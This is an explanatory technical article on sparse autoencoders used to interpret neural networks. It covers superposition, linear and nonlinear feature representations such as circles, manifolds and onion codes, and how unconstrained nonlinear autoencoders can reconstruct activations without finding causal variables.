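# Nonlinear sparse autoencoders: why good reconstruction can miss a network's causal variables, and which constraints help

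## Sparse autoencoders, features and causal variables

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It converts the numbers at one layer of the larger network into a longer list in which almost every entry is zero, then rebuilds the original numbers from the few nonzero entries. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use sparse autoencoders in the hope that each entry will stand for something the larger network uses. The standard design rebuilds the numbers as a weighted sum of fixed directions. A nonlinear sparse autoencoder allows more flexible functions in encoding, rebuilding or both, so it can capture information that sums of directions miss. But these functions can also rebuild the numbers perfectly from a list that has nothing to do with how the larger network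 works, so the difficulty with nonlinear designs is to capture the extra information while preventing this.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers, called the activation and written x, which later layers use. A neuron is one coordinate of this vector. The simplest way to interpret a network is to check what each neuron responds to. This sometimes works in image models, where some neurons fire only for curves, but it mostly fails in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to unrelated things like these.

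One explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, such as "this text is in Korean". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in a toy network that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network represented four of them, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

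Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use three colours in two dimensions to explain why it matters that features are rarely active. Red is the direction (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2). A colour is stored as the sum of these directions, each weighted by its amount. Dark red, with amounts (1/3, 0, 0), is stored at the point (1/3, 0). Salmon pink, with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3), is stored at the same point because the green and blue together cancel two thirds of the red, so the point alone can't distinguish the two colours. If we exclude colours that mix all three, each point represents exactly one colour, but we can no longer represent salmon or white. A real layer has many more dimensions, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the layer can hold many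 more features than neurons if only a few are active at once.

Superposition is probably not the only reason a neuron responds to several features. Bricken and colleagues also describe a model with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is about 0.8; if it fires for two, the loss is about 0.7. Training therefore favours a neuron that responds to two features, even though the model has no superposition. This helped persuade them to stop trying to build networks whose neurons each respond to one feature, and to decompose the activations of ordinary networks instead.

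### The standard sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of a few feature directions, then finding the directions is an old problem from signal processing called dictionary learning. Given many vectors x, one looks for a set of directions (the dictionary) and, for each x, a short list of coefficients that rebuilds it. Conventional algorithms search for the coefficients afresh for every vector, which, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, does not scale to modern language models. A sparse autoencoder instead trains a function that predicts them in one step. Bricken and colleagues applied the idea to a language model in 2023, and so, with a close variant, did Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. The standard form has an encoder and a decoder:

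z = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d z + b_d

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The vector z is the code for x, and each of its coordinates z_i is a latent. W_e and W_d are matrices, b_e and b_d constant offsets, and training adjusts all four so as to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

which is the squared error of the rebuilt activation x̂ plus a sparsity penalty, with λ setting the weight of the penalty. There are usually many more latents than neurons. Bricken and colleagues had 512 neurons, tried between 512 and 131,072 latents, and trained on 8 billion activations.

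For example, a small linear decoder might map three latents to two-dimensional activations, with no offset and with (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) as the columns of W_d. The code (2, 0, 0) decodes to (2, 0), and (2, 0, 1) decodes to (2.6, 0.8). The code (0, 3, 0) decodes to (0, 3), and (0, 3, 1) decodes to (0.6, 3.8). In both cases, raising the third latent from 0 to 1 adds (0.6, 0.8), and raising it to 2 would add twice that. A linear decoder therefore gives each latent a fixed meaning, because the latent always adds the same direction in proportion to its value, whatever the values of the other latents.

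The codes (0, 0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8, 0) both rebuild the activation (0.6, 0.8) exactly, and the sparsity penalty exists to choose between them. L0, the number of nonzero latents, is 1 for the first code and 2 for the second. L1, the sum of the latents' absolute values (written ‖z‖₁ above), is 1 for the first and 1.4 for the second. L0 is the more natural measure of how short a description is, but it is hard to train on because it stays constant while a latent shrinks and then jumps when the latent reaches zero. Gradient descent improves a network by following slopes, and L0 has no slope to follow. L1 does, so the loss uses L1.

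L1 has two side effects. The first is a bias towards small values. For the activation (0.6, 0.8) with λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest at z₃ = 0.9, although the correct value is 1, because lowering z₃ from 1 to 0.9 adds only 0.01 to the squared error and takes 0.02 off the penalty. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) avoids this shrinkage with a TopK encoder, which keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then the squared error alone, and the designer sets L0 directly by choosing k.

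The other side effect is that the penalty can fall without any reduction in the number of nonzero latents. If the third column is made ten times longer, to (6, 8), the code (0, 0, 0.1) reconstructs the same activation with a tenth of the penalty. Lengthening the column further brings the penalty closer to zero. To prevent this, Cunningham and colleagues hold every dictionary direction at length one, and Bricken and colleagues do the same with the columns of W_d. This works with a linear decoder because only a column's length can compensate for a rescaled latent.

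Researchers still followed this pattern in 2026. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Alibaba's Qwen3 language models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, they covered every layer, with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents and a target L0 of 80 or 160. Their encoder zeroes each latent that falls below its learned threshold, and they penalise L0 directly, using an approximate gradient. The decoder is still a matrix times the code plus an offset, as in 2023.

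### The assumption inside the decoder

Such a decoder suits activations that are sums of a few directions. Under the linear representation hypothesis, activations have this form. In the version of Elhage and colleagues, each feature has its own direction, and an activation is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's value. The features can be arbitrarily complicated functions of the input text, but the step from feature values to activation has to be linear. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) writes the hypothesis as x = Dz, where D is a matrix of directions and z is sparse, and uses that equation to motivate the sparse autoencoder.

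Elhage and colleagues argue for the hypothesis from the way networks are built. Most of a network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature lies along a direction. They expect other formats to be inefficient because a feature would take several layers to unpack. Another piece of evidence is that in some word embeddings (vectors that stand for words), "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". Such evidence is less consistent than its fame suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites one set of word embeddings that scored 75% on one test of such analogies but below 30% on a larger one.

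Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, that all the features a network uses lie along directions, from a weak form, that some do. The strong form has known counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. They doubt that the weak form is specific enough to be called a hypothesis. Whether a feature appears linear can also depend on how researchers describe it. They cite an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a network trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes, which are classifiers that predict a property from a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, were only 62–75% accurate at distinguishing black pieces from white, but 99% accurate at distinguishing the current player's pieces from the opponent's. So an apparent failure of linearity may only mean that the researcher picked the wrong feature. Much of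 the literature in the survey assumes the hypothesis without testing it, and uses it to justify tools such as the sparse autoencoder.

### Causal variables

A network can represent a property without using it. A simple algorithm helps make "using" precise. Its input is four objects, a, b, c and d, and its output is the truth value of (a = b) = (c = d). It first computes P, whether a equals b, then Q, whether c equals d, and answers "true" if P and Q agree. For example, if the objects are a triangle, a triangle, a circle and a square, P is true and Q is false, so the answer is "false".

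P and Q are the causal variables of this algorithm. A causal variable is an intermediate quantity that the later computation depends on, so changing it alone changes the output in a predictable way. If we set Q to true and leave the four objects as they are, the answer becomes "true". Anyone who knows the final step can predict this without looking at the shapes.

P and Q are part of the algorithm as written, but a network that gives all the right answers might not represent them. It might keep the four shapes and look up the answer in one step. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on this task until it made no mistakes, and then searched for P and Q. They found a rotation of a layer's coordinates after which one block of numbers behaved as P and another as Q. When they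 replaced a block's value with its value from a different input, the output changed as it would in the algorithm, in every case they tried. They could not split the network's representation of "a equals b" into a representation of a and one of b. A language model that they trained to judge whether one word entails another (as "dog" entails "mammal") passed the same copying test, but its apparent variable for entailment could be split into the identities of the two words.

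### Rebuilding, describing and explaining

A person who trains a sparse autoencoder may want accurate reconstructions of the activations, a readable description of the data that runs through the network, or the variables that the network computes with. The loss measures only reconstruction error and sparsity, so an autoencoder can score well without finding those variables, as the equality task shows. Suppose a layer stores the shape of a, the shape of b and the truth of P along perpendicular directions of length one. Two triangles then switch on three directions, for "a is a triangle", "b is a triangle" and P. An autoencoder with enough latents can use one latent for this whole combination, another for two circles, and so on for every possible pair. L0 for the pair drops from 3 to 1 and L1 from 3 to about 1.7. Reconstruction is still perfect and every latent is easy to name, but no latent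 represents P. This can happen with an ordinary linear decoder, and the sparsity penalty favors it.

Even reconstruction quality is hard to judge. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations. It scored 98.2% on a common measure, which compares the damage to the model's predictions from using reconstructed activations with the damage from setting the activations to zero. Yet with the reconstructed activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. They also point out that even perfect reconstruction would not guarantee structure worth studying, because an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent could reconstruct everything without having any such structure.

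Readable latents can come from the data alone. As a control, Bricken and colleagues trained an autoencoder on a transformer (the standard language-model architecture) whose weights were random, so it had learned nothing. Human raters preferred the latents from the trained network, but an automated rating gave the random network's latents the higher median score, partly because many of them fired on just one token (a word or piece of a word) and were therefore trivial to describe. I would not infer much about what a network has learned from a list of nicely labelled latents.

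Intervening on a latent gives better evidence of whether it affects the network's outputs. One latent fires on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. When Bricken and colleagues subtracted its direction from the activations, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters, so this latent, at least, affects what the network does. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, still thought that standard training gave only indirect reason to expect such latents, so they trained autoencoders to preserve the network's outputs instead. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that decomposing activations in isolation is likely to yield "features of the activations, not features of the model".

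*Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that, with a linear decoder, the activations determine the dictionary up to the order and scaling of its columns if the codes are exactly sparse and the active latents occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Real activations break these conditions because features occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together, no objective based on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

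That guarantee depends on the decoder being linear, and so does the fixed meaning of each latent. But networks compute nonlinear functions, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the formal account of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm does not require linearity. We can therefore let the encoder and decoder be any functions, z = E(x) and x̂ = D(z). This can only make the activations easier to reconstruct, but it may not help us find the variables that the network computes with.

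## What makes a feature nonlinear, and the evidence that networks have such features

A nonlinear decoder is worth its risks only if networks have features that a linear decoder cannot rebuild, or can rebuild only with many latents. Researchers have reported many nonlinear features, but they use "nonlinear" in four senses. It can mean that a feature is a nonlinear function of the input, that it needs several dimensions, that it traces a curve as its value changes, or that it cannot be read from the activation with a weighted sum. A linear decoder can rebuild more of these features than one might expect.

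### Hard to compute, simple to store

The first step of the equality task, checking whether a equals b, is nonlinear in the mildest sense. Suppose a and b are each 0 or 1. No formula w₁a + w₂b + c equals 1 when a and b match and 0 when they differ. For any weights, the formula's values at (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same sum as its values at (0, 1) and (1, 0), but to compute equality, those sums would have to be 2 and 0.

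One layer with a ReLU overcomes this. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a hand-built network whose first layer computes ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a). Both numbers are 0 if a and b match, and exactly one of them is 1 if they differ, so one minus their sum is the answer. From this layer on, a weighted sum is enough to compute it. The trained network in the previous section was similar, since rotating its coordinates was enough to expose the equality variables.

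This kind of nonlinearity does not justify changing the decoder. Once the network represents the result of a computation along a direction, a linear decoder needs only one latent for it, however complex the computation was.

### Features that need more than one dimension

Some features cannot be represented along a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) studied the circle on which language models arrange the days of the week. To rule out mere pairs of one-dimensional features, they call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift of its coordinates, it splits into statistically independent parts (as a place might into latitude and longitude) or into parts that are never active together (as a dog's breed might, with one direction for each breed). Seven points spaced evenly around a circle do not split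 in either way. Whichever way the axes point, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possibilities for the other, and no straight line passes through more than two of the points.

To search for irreducible features, they started from ordinary sparse autoencoders with linear decoders, trained on the openly available language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped latents with similar decoder directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and scored each resulting cloud of points by how irreducible it was. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the ones for days, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th.

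They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 day questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On 144 similar questions about months, Mistral got 125 right and Llama got 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 of the day questions and 10 of the month questions right, so a model can have the circles without being able to calculate with them.

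Engels and colleagues used a linear probe to find the plane of the circle in Mistral and Llama. They then moved the point for one day to the position of another and set everything outside the plane to its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole layer from a prompt about the other day. When they tried other points in the plane, Mistral's answer followed the angle. Phrases like "very late on Monday" landed slightly towards Tuesday. The edit worked nearly as well in the plane found using the sparse autoencoder's latents.

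This is good evidence that the circle is a causal variable. But the circle lies in a plane, and an autoencoder with a linear decoder had already found it. Engels and colleagues accept that such features are linear in the sense that they occupy a low-dimensional linear subspace, and dispute only that one dimension is enough.

A linear decoder can rebuild every point on a circle of radius one from two latents along the axes of the plane, provided that its offset shifts the circle so that neither latent has to be negative. Without that shift, ReLU latents need at least three directions, for example 120 degrees apart, with up to two active at a time. The sparsity penalty discourages these compact solutions because a day that lies between two directions, like the activation (0.6, 0.8) in the previous section, has a lower L0 and L1 if it has its own latent. Training therefore favours seven latents,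 one for each day, which is why Engels and colleagues expected to find many decoder directions in the same plane.

Seven latents can reconstruct seven fixed points exactly. If the feature also takes values in between, such as late on Monday, activating only one latent at a time leaves an error. With seven evenly spaced directions, the worst error is 43% of the circle's radius. Getting it below 10% takes 32 directions, and below 1% takes 315. A nonlinear decoder could reconstruct every point exactly from one latent that holds the angle θ, by computing (cos θ, sin θ).

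### Curved manifolds

The circle of days is a simple feature manifold, the curve or surface that an activation traces as a feature's value varies. A circle and a helix each have one degree of freedom, but a circle occupies two dimensions and a helix occupies three. A nonlinear decoder could in principle use one latent for each degree of freedom, while a linear decoder needs at least one for each dimension.

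Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for manifolds in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote prompts in which one value varied, such as the temperature outside or the date, and recorded the activation at the last token. Years formed a helix, days a circle, and colours a bowl-shaped surface. They classed temperature, age, formality and sentence length as lines. To see whether these shapes affect the output, they moved an activation in small steps from the average for one range of values to the average for the next. For temperature, the probabilities of words like "freezing", "chilly" and "hot" changed smoothly along the way. So the model uses the position along the curve, but it is less clear whether it uses the bend, because a feature stored along a straight line would also produce smooth changes.

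Bhalla and colleagues mainly studied how sparse autoencoders handle such shapes. In their terms, an autoencoder captures a manifold if a small fixed group of latents, no more than the manifold has dimensions, rebuilds all of it. It tiles the manifold if different latents cover different stretches. They trained five designs on 500 million tokens, with up to 65,536 latents, and analysed the autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations. For each manifold, they selected the most useful latents one by one and measured how well the group rebuilt it. On average, reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents passed the number of dimensions that the manifold occupies. For the years, most autoencoders had some latents for the last digit, which fired every ten years, and others for the decade. The autoencoders usually represented a manifold with a mixture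 of overlapping and partly redundant latents, which the researchers call dilution, rather than cleanly capturing or tiling it.

A linear decoder can avoid this. In a synthetic test, they mixed 48 known manifolds in 128 dimensions, with four present in each sample. TopK autoencoders came closer to capture with about four active latents than with fewer or more. They also prove that an idealised encoder will capture an m-dimensional manifold if reconstruction is good, some m decoder directions span exactly the manifold's subspace, and the cosine between any two directions in the whole dictionary stays below 1/(2m − 1), which is 1/3 for a circle. If training has given each day of the week its own direction, neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62, so the guarantee does not apply.

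Bhalla and colleagues point out that an autoencoder that tiles a manifold but reconstructs well must still preserve the geometry somewhere in its code. When they compared autoencoders, individual latents matched poorly, but the codes agreed closely on points along the same manifold. However, the latents don't directly show which of them belong together. Bhalla and colleagues tried to recover this grouping from which latents fire together and which exclude each other. This separated colours, days and temperature more cleanly than comparing decoder directions did, but they regard it as a workaround, because latents that respond to a mixture of things blur the pattern. They would prefer autoencoders that treat a manifold as one object.

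### Onion codes

A feature is nonlinear in the strongest sense if no weighted sum of the activation's components gives its value. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found such features in small recurrent networks built from gated recurrent units (GRUs). A GRU reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps what it has read in a single vector, its state. The networks had to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them. The smallest networks marked each token's position by the size of its contribution to the state rather than its direction. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network recovers the sequence by peeling off one layer at a time.

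For example, suppose there are two tokens, a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), and the state is the first token plus 0.3 times the second. The sequence aa gives (1.3, 0), ab gives (1, 0.3), ba gives (0.3, 1) and bb gives (0, 1.3). These four states lie in that order on a straight line. Along the line, the first token goes a, a, b, b, so a weighted sum and a threshold can read it. The second token goes a, b, a, b, so no weighted sum and threshold can separate the a's from the b's. The network can still recover the second token in two steps. It identifies the first token from the larger coordinate, then subtracts that token at full size, which leaves the second token scaled by 0.3.

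In the trained networks, learned gates control how much each new token changes the state. In the small networks, these gates close gradually over the sequence, so later tokens enter the state at a smaller scale.

To test this account, Csordás and colleagues edited the final state and checked whether the network then repeated the sequence with the matching change. One edit swaps a linear subspace assigned to a single position, and another swaps a subspace assigned to a pair of neighbouring tokens. The onion edit subtracts the old token's vector and adds the new one's, both scaled for the position. The table gives the average accuracy over five training runs.

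| Size of the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear edit, single tokens | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Linear edit, pairs of tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion edit | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

At sizes 48 and 64, only the onion edit works, even though those networks repeat at least 95% of sequences perfectly. But the onion edit also works at size 1,024, where every position has its own linear subspace, so its success alone does not show that a network uses an onion code. The failure of the linear edits is just as important to the evidence that the small networks use one. Probe results also support this conclusion. At size 64, a linear probe and a small nonlinear network both failed to predict the whole sequence at once, and the probes that succeeded removed the tokens one at a time. A flexible function was therefore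 not enough to recover the sequence in practice, at least with ordinary training.

Even so, a linear decoder could rebuild most of such a state. Csordás and colleagues write the state as a sum of scaled token vectors plus a remainder, so a linear decoder could supply everything but the remainder with one latent for each token in each position, or 270 latents with at most nine active. The encoder is the obstacle. In the two-token example, a latent for "a in second place" would have to be on, off, on and off along the line of four states, but a standard latent, ReLU(w·x + b), can only rise or only fall along a line. Sparsity does not encourage the right code either, because the state for aa, (1.3, 0), needs one active latent if the code lumps the two a's together and two if it keeps them apart.

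It is unclear how far this carries over to language models, because Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, and onion codes suit a sequence that the network reads back in a fixed order. They suggest that lack of space favours such codes, since a network with a 64-dimensional state would otherwise need about 300 distinguishable directions. Language models also have many more features than dimensions, so lack of space may favour onion codes there too.

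### Nonlinear storage or the wrong label?

In the networks of size 256, linear edits to single tokens worked only 18% of the time, but linear edits to pairs of tokens worked 97% of the time. A researcher who had tried only single tokens might have wrongly concluded that these networks store the sequence nonlinearly.

A study of a language model trained on Othello games found a nonlinear representation of the board. But, as the previous section described, linear probes succeed when they are trained to distinguish the current player's pieces from the opponent's, instead of black from white. Let m be 1 if a piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The piece is black if m × t is 1 and white if it is −1. If the network stores m and t along two directions, no weighted sum of them gives the colour, for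 the same reason that no weighted sum gives equality. A nonlinear probe can multiply them, so it will read the colour correctly even though the network stores both quantities linearly.

The success of a nonlinear probe is therefore poor evidence of nonlinear storage. Whether the circle of days counts as a nonlinear feature depends on which variable we choose to represent the day. The day's number, from 1 to 7, is not a linear function of position on the circle, but the cosine and sine of the day's angle are.

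Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no pretrained large language model was known to store a causal variable nonlinearly. They counted the circles as multi-dimensional linear features. The manifolds that Bhalla and colleagues reported in 2026 affect the model's output, but a small number of linear components describes them well, so by the same standard they are multi-dimensional linear features too.

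The lack of examples is weaker evidence than it sounds, though, because much of the research assumes linearity, as Geiger, Harding and Icard also note. Methods that assume it would miss an onion code, just as the linear edits did in the small recurrent networks.

### The part of the error that linear maps miss

Nonlinear features might also be found in what sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined published autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B and two of Google's Gemma 2 models. They collected about 247,000 activations and fitted a linear map from the activation x to the error x − x̂. On held-out activations, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error, depending on the autoencoder. They call the rest nonlinear error. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, nonlinear error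 at fixed L0 stayed roughly constant as the number of latents grew by orders of magnitude. If that trend continues, larger autoencoders alone will not remove it.

Linear features can also produce this leftover, so it isn't a reliable measure of how much the network stores nonlinearly. Suppose an activation is v times a fixed direction, with v between 0 and 1, and the latent for that direction switches on only above 0.5. Because of this threshold in the encoder, the error is v below 0.5 and zero above it, which no linear function of v matches, even though the feature itself is linear.

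Engels and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder itself introduces most of the nonlinear error. To check their method, they treated an autoencoder's reconstructions, which are sparse sums of known directions, as activations and added random noise in two places. Noise in these artificial activations simulated dense content that a sparse code cannot represent, and it raised their estimate of such content, which they derive from the linearly predictable error (correlation 0.98). Noise in the autoencoder's output simulated its own mistakes, and it raised the nonlinear error (correlation 0.90). They list onion-like features as one possible ingredient of the dense content. If they are right, much of what a network stores nonlinearly could end up in the error they call linear.

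Random noise is a crude substitute for a structured nonlinear feature, so this test is inconclusive. In another experiment, they kept the decoder but replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best latents. The total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed. If a poor choice of latents were the main cause of the nonlinear error, that error should have fallen too. Imperfect decoder directions, the limit on active latents, or real nonlinear features might still explain it.

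The nonlinear error seems to differ from linear features that haven't been discovered yet. A new sparse autoencoder trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear error, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. Engels and colleagues also found that when they added either kind of error back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions recovered roughly in proportion to the amount restored.

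### How strong the motive is

The case for using a nonlinear autoencoder on language models is real but modest. A linear decoder can reconstruct the circles and curves that researchers have found so far, but it spreads each feature over many latents that make sense only as a group. A nonlinear decoder could represent the same feature with one or two latents, which would make the code easier to read. It might also make edits more reliable, since changing a single latent in the linear code can push an activation off the curve. The decoder doesn't need to be able to learn arbitrary functions, because milder designs with quadratic decoders or small subspaces are meant to address the same problem.

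The small recurrent networks provide stronger evidence, but it supports using a better encoder rather than an unrestricted decoder. Their states are still sums of token vectors, and the difficulty is identifying which tokens were included. Justifying an unrestricted decoder would require a causal variable whose contribution to the activation changes with the values of other features, so that no fixed set of directions could practically represent it. None of these studies reports such a variable in a language model.

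## How an unconstrained autoencoder reconstructs without finding variables

If the encoder E and the decoder D may be any functions, training looks for the pair with the lowest average, over all activations x, of

‖x − D(E(x))‖² + λ h(E(x))

where h is a sparsity penalty such as L0 or L1. Complicated functions cost nothing in this loss, and no term depends on what the network's later layers do with the activation. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, point out for a related design that the penalty has no effect inside the decoder either, so a flexible decoder can expand a sparse code into a dense mixture of directions for free.

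This allows several kinds of degenerate solution. Some require a decoder so large or so steep that training is unlikely to find them, but another requires only a single multiplication.

### Memorising the training set

Suppose we number the training activations from 1 to N. The encoder maps each activation to its number, and the decoder looks up that number in a table to return the activation. The code has one latent, L0 is 1, and the error on the training set is zero. But the latent is useless as a causal variable, because changing it from 1,041 to 1,042 swaps one activation for another that may have nothing in common with it, and any other numbering would reconstruct the activations just as well.

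Adding noise to the code doesn't necessarily prevent this. A variational autoencoder adds random noise to its latents during training. Lu and colleagues cite a 2018 theorem by Dai and colleagues showing that, with a powerful enough decoder, such a model can reconstruct a finite training set perfectly from one active latent, whatever the structure of the data.

The table needs a lot of storage, though. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations of 512 numbers each, so a decoder that memorised them would have to hold about 4 trillion numbers in its weights. It would also fail on activations outside the table, so measuring the error on fresh data would reveal the memorisation. Memorisation is mainly a danger when the dataset is small relative to the decoder. Even a mildly nonlinear decoder can grow large enough to create that danger. *PolySAE* (2026) adds products of latents to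 the decoder's usual weighted sum. It restricts these products because 65,536 latents form about 2 billion pairs, and a separate term for every pair or triple would carry a high risk of overfitting.

A linear decoder can also memorise the training set if it has one latent for each activation. Gao and colleagues scale every activation to length one before encoding it. If column n of the decoder is the nth activation, and the encoder uses the same vectors, then the largest latent is the one for the activation being encoded, because the inner product of two vectors of length one is greatest when they are equal. A TopK autoencoder with k = 1 then reconstructs the training set perfectly. Gao and colleagues note that in the limit of infinite width, their autoencoders would be optimal before any training.

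In practice, limited width prevents this when the decoder is linear. The largest autoencoder that Gao and colleagues trained had 16 million latents for 40 billion tokens, or 2,500 tokens per latent. Limiting the width doesn't prevent it when the decoder is nonlinear, because the value of a single latent can encode the index.

### Two variables in one latent

A degenerate code can also work on unseen activations. Suppose that a layer stores two variables, a and b, each between 0 and 1, along perpendicular directions. An autoencoder could give each variable its own latent, but a digit-interleaved code stores both in one latent by alternating their decimal digits. For a = 0.37 and b = 0.82, the latent is z = 0.3872. The decoder recovers a from the first and third digits, and b from the second and fourth. Compared with using two latents, this lowers L0 from 2 to 1 and L1 from 1.19 to about 0.39.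 The same rule works for every a and b, so testing reconstruction on new data won't reveal the problem.

Editing the latent can change both variables at once. Adding 0.05 to 0.3872 gives 0.4372, which moves a from 0.37 to 0.47 and b from 0.82 to 0.32. If the network next checks whether b is above 0.5, an edit meant to raise a slightly has reversed the answer. Smaller edits are no more predictable. Adding 0.01 to 0.3872 raises b by 0.1 and leaves a unchanged, but adding another 0.01 raises a by 0.1 and drops b from 0.92 to 0.02.

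The same trick works for more variables, as long as the latent has enough precision. A 32-bit number holds about seven decimal digits, which is enough for three variables with two digits each. Setting k too low in a TopK encoder can even encourage packing. With k = 1, the digit-interleaved code can reconstruct both a and b, unlike the code with separate latents.

A decoder for this code has to be very jagged, because the last digit of b climbs from 0 to 9 and drops back a thousand times as z rises from 0 to 1. A ReLU decoder with one hidden layer of n units can produce at most n + 1 straight pieces from a single latent. Decoding two digits of each variable therefore takes about 2,000 hidden units, and each further digit of precision takes 100 times as many. A deeper decoder could extract one digit per layer with a couple of dozen units in each, so size alone does not rule out the code.

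It is much less clear that gradient descent would find this solution. The decoder's slope at any point reflects only the last digits, so it doesn't show how to correct the earlier ones. The small recurrent networks in the previous section did learn to separate tokens by scale, somewhat as digits separate values by place. But when Csordás and colleagues trained a nonlinear probe to read a whole sequence from such a state at once, it failed.

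### What continuity rules out

The digit-interleaved code also has jumps. The activations (0.39, 0.82) and (0.40, 0.82) are neighbours, but their codes are 0.3892 and 0.4802. Any lossless code from a plane to a line must jump somewhere, because a continuous code would give some pairs of different points the same value. Every circle in the plane contains such a pair. If two opposite points move half a turn around the circle, they swap places, so the difference between their codes changes sign. With a continuous code, this difference changes continuously, so it must be zero at some position, where the two opposite points have the same code.

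The decoder returns the same reconstruction for both of those points, so the error for at least one of them is no smaller than the circle's radius. In a unit square, a continuous encoder with one latent must therefore have an error of at least 0.5 somewhere.

Continuity alone does not exclude packing, because training minimises the average error. A continuous encoder can change very steeply where the digit-interleaved code jumps, which confines its large errors to strips so thin that few activations fall in them. Excluding packing requires a limit on how steep the functions are.

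The length of a curve shows how steep the decoder must be. With one latent and a continuous decoder, all the reconstructions lie on a curve. Suppose that this curve passes within ε of every point in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length one. The points within ε of the curve form a tube around it. The volume of the tube is at most about the length of the curve times V ε^(d−1), where V is the volume of a ball of radius one in d − 1 dimensions. The tube has to contain the whole cube, which has volume 1, so the length of the curve must be at least about

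1/(V ε^(d−1))

For ε = 0.01, the length is 50 in two dimensions (where V is 2), about 3,200 in three, 20 million in five and 3 × 10¹⁷ in ten. If the latent runs from 0 to 1, the decoder's average slope must be as large as the length. With ten variables, an error of 10⁻¹⁷ in the latent would move the reconstruction three units along the curve. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic is not that precise, so one latent cannot accurately encode ten variables.

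Packing two variables roughly into one latent is easy, however. If a and b are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, a single latent can explain 98% of their variance by giving the position along a curve that runs back and forth across the unit square in five evenly spaced rows. The decoder needs only nine straight pieces, five for the rows and four for the links between them. Yet the latent has no fixed meaning, because raising it raises a in the first row and lowers a in the second. For comparison, Bhalla and colleagues analysed autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variance in a language model's activations. Real autoencoders tolerate errors much larger than 1%, so rough packing is a more realistic threat than exact interleaving of digits.

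### Shrinking the code

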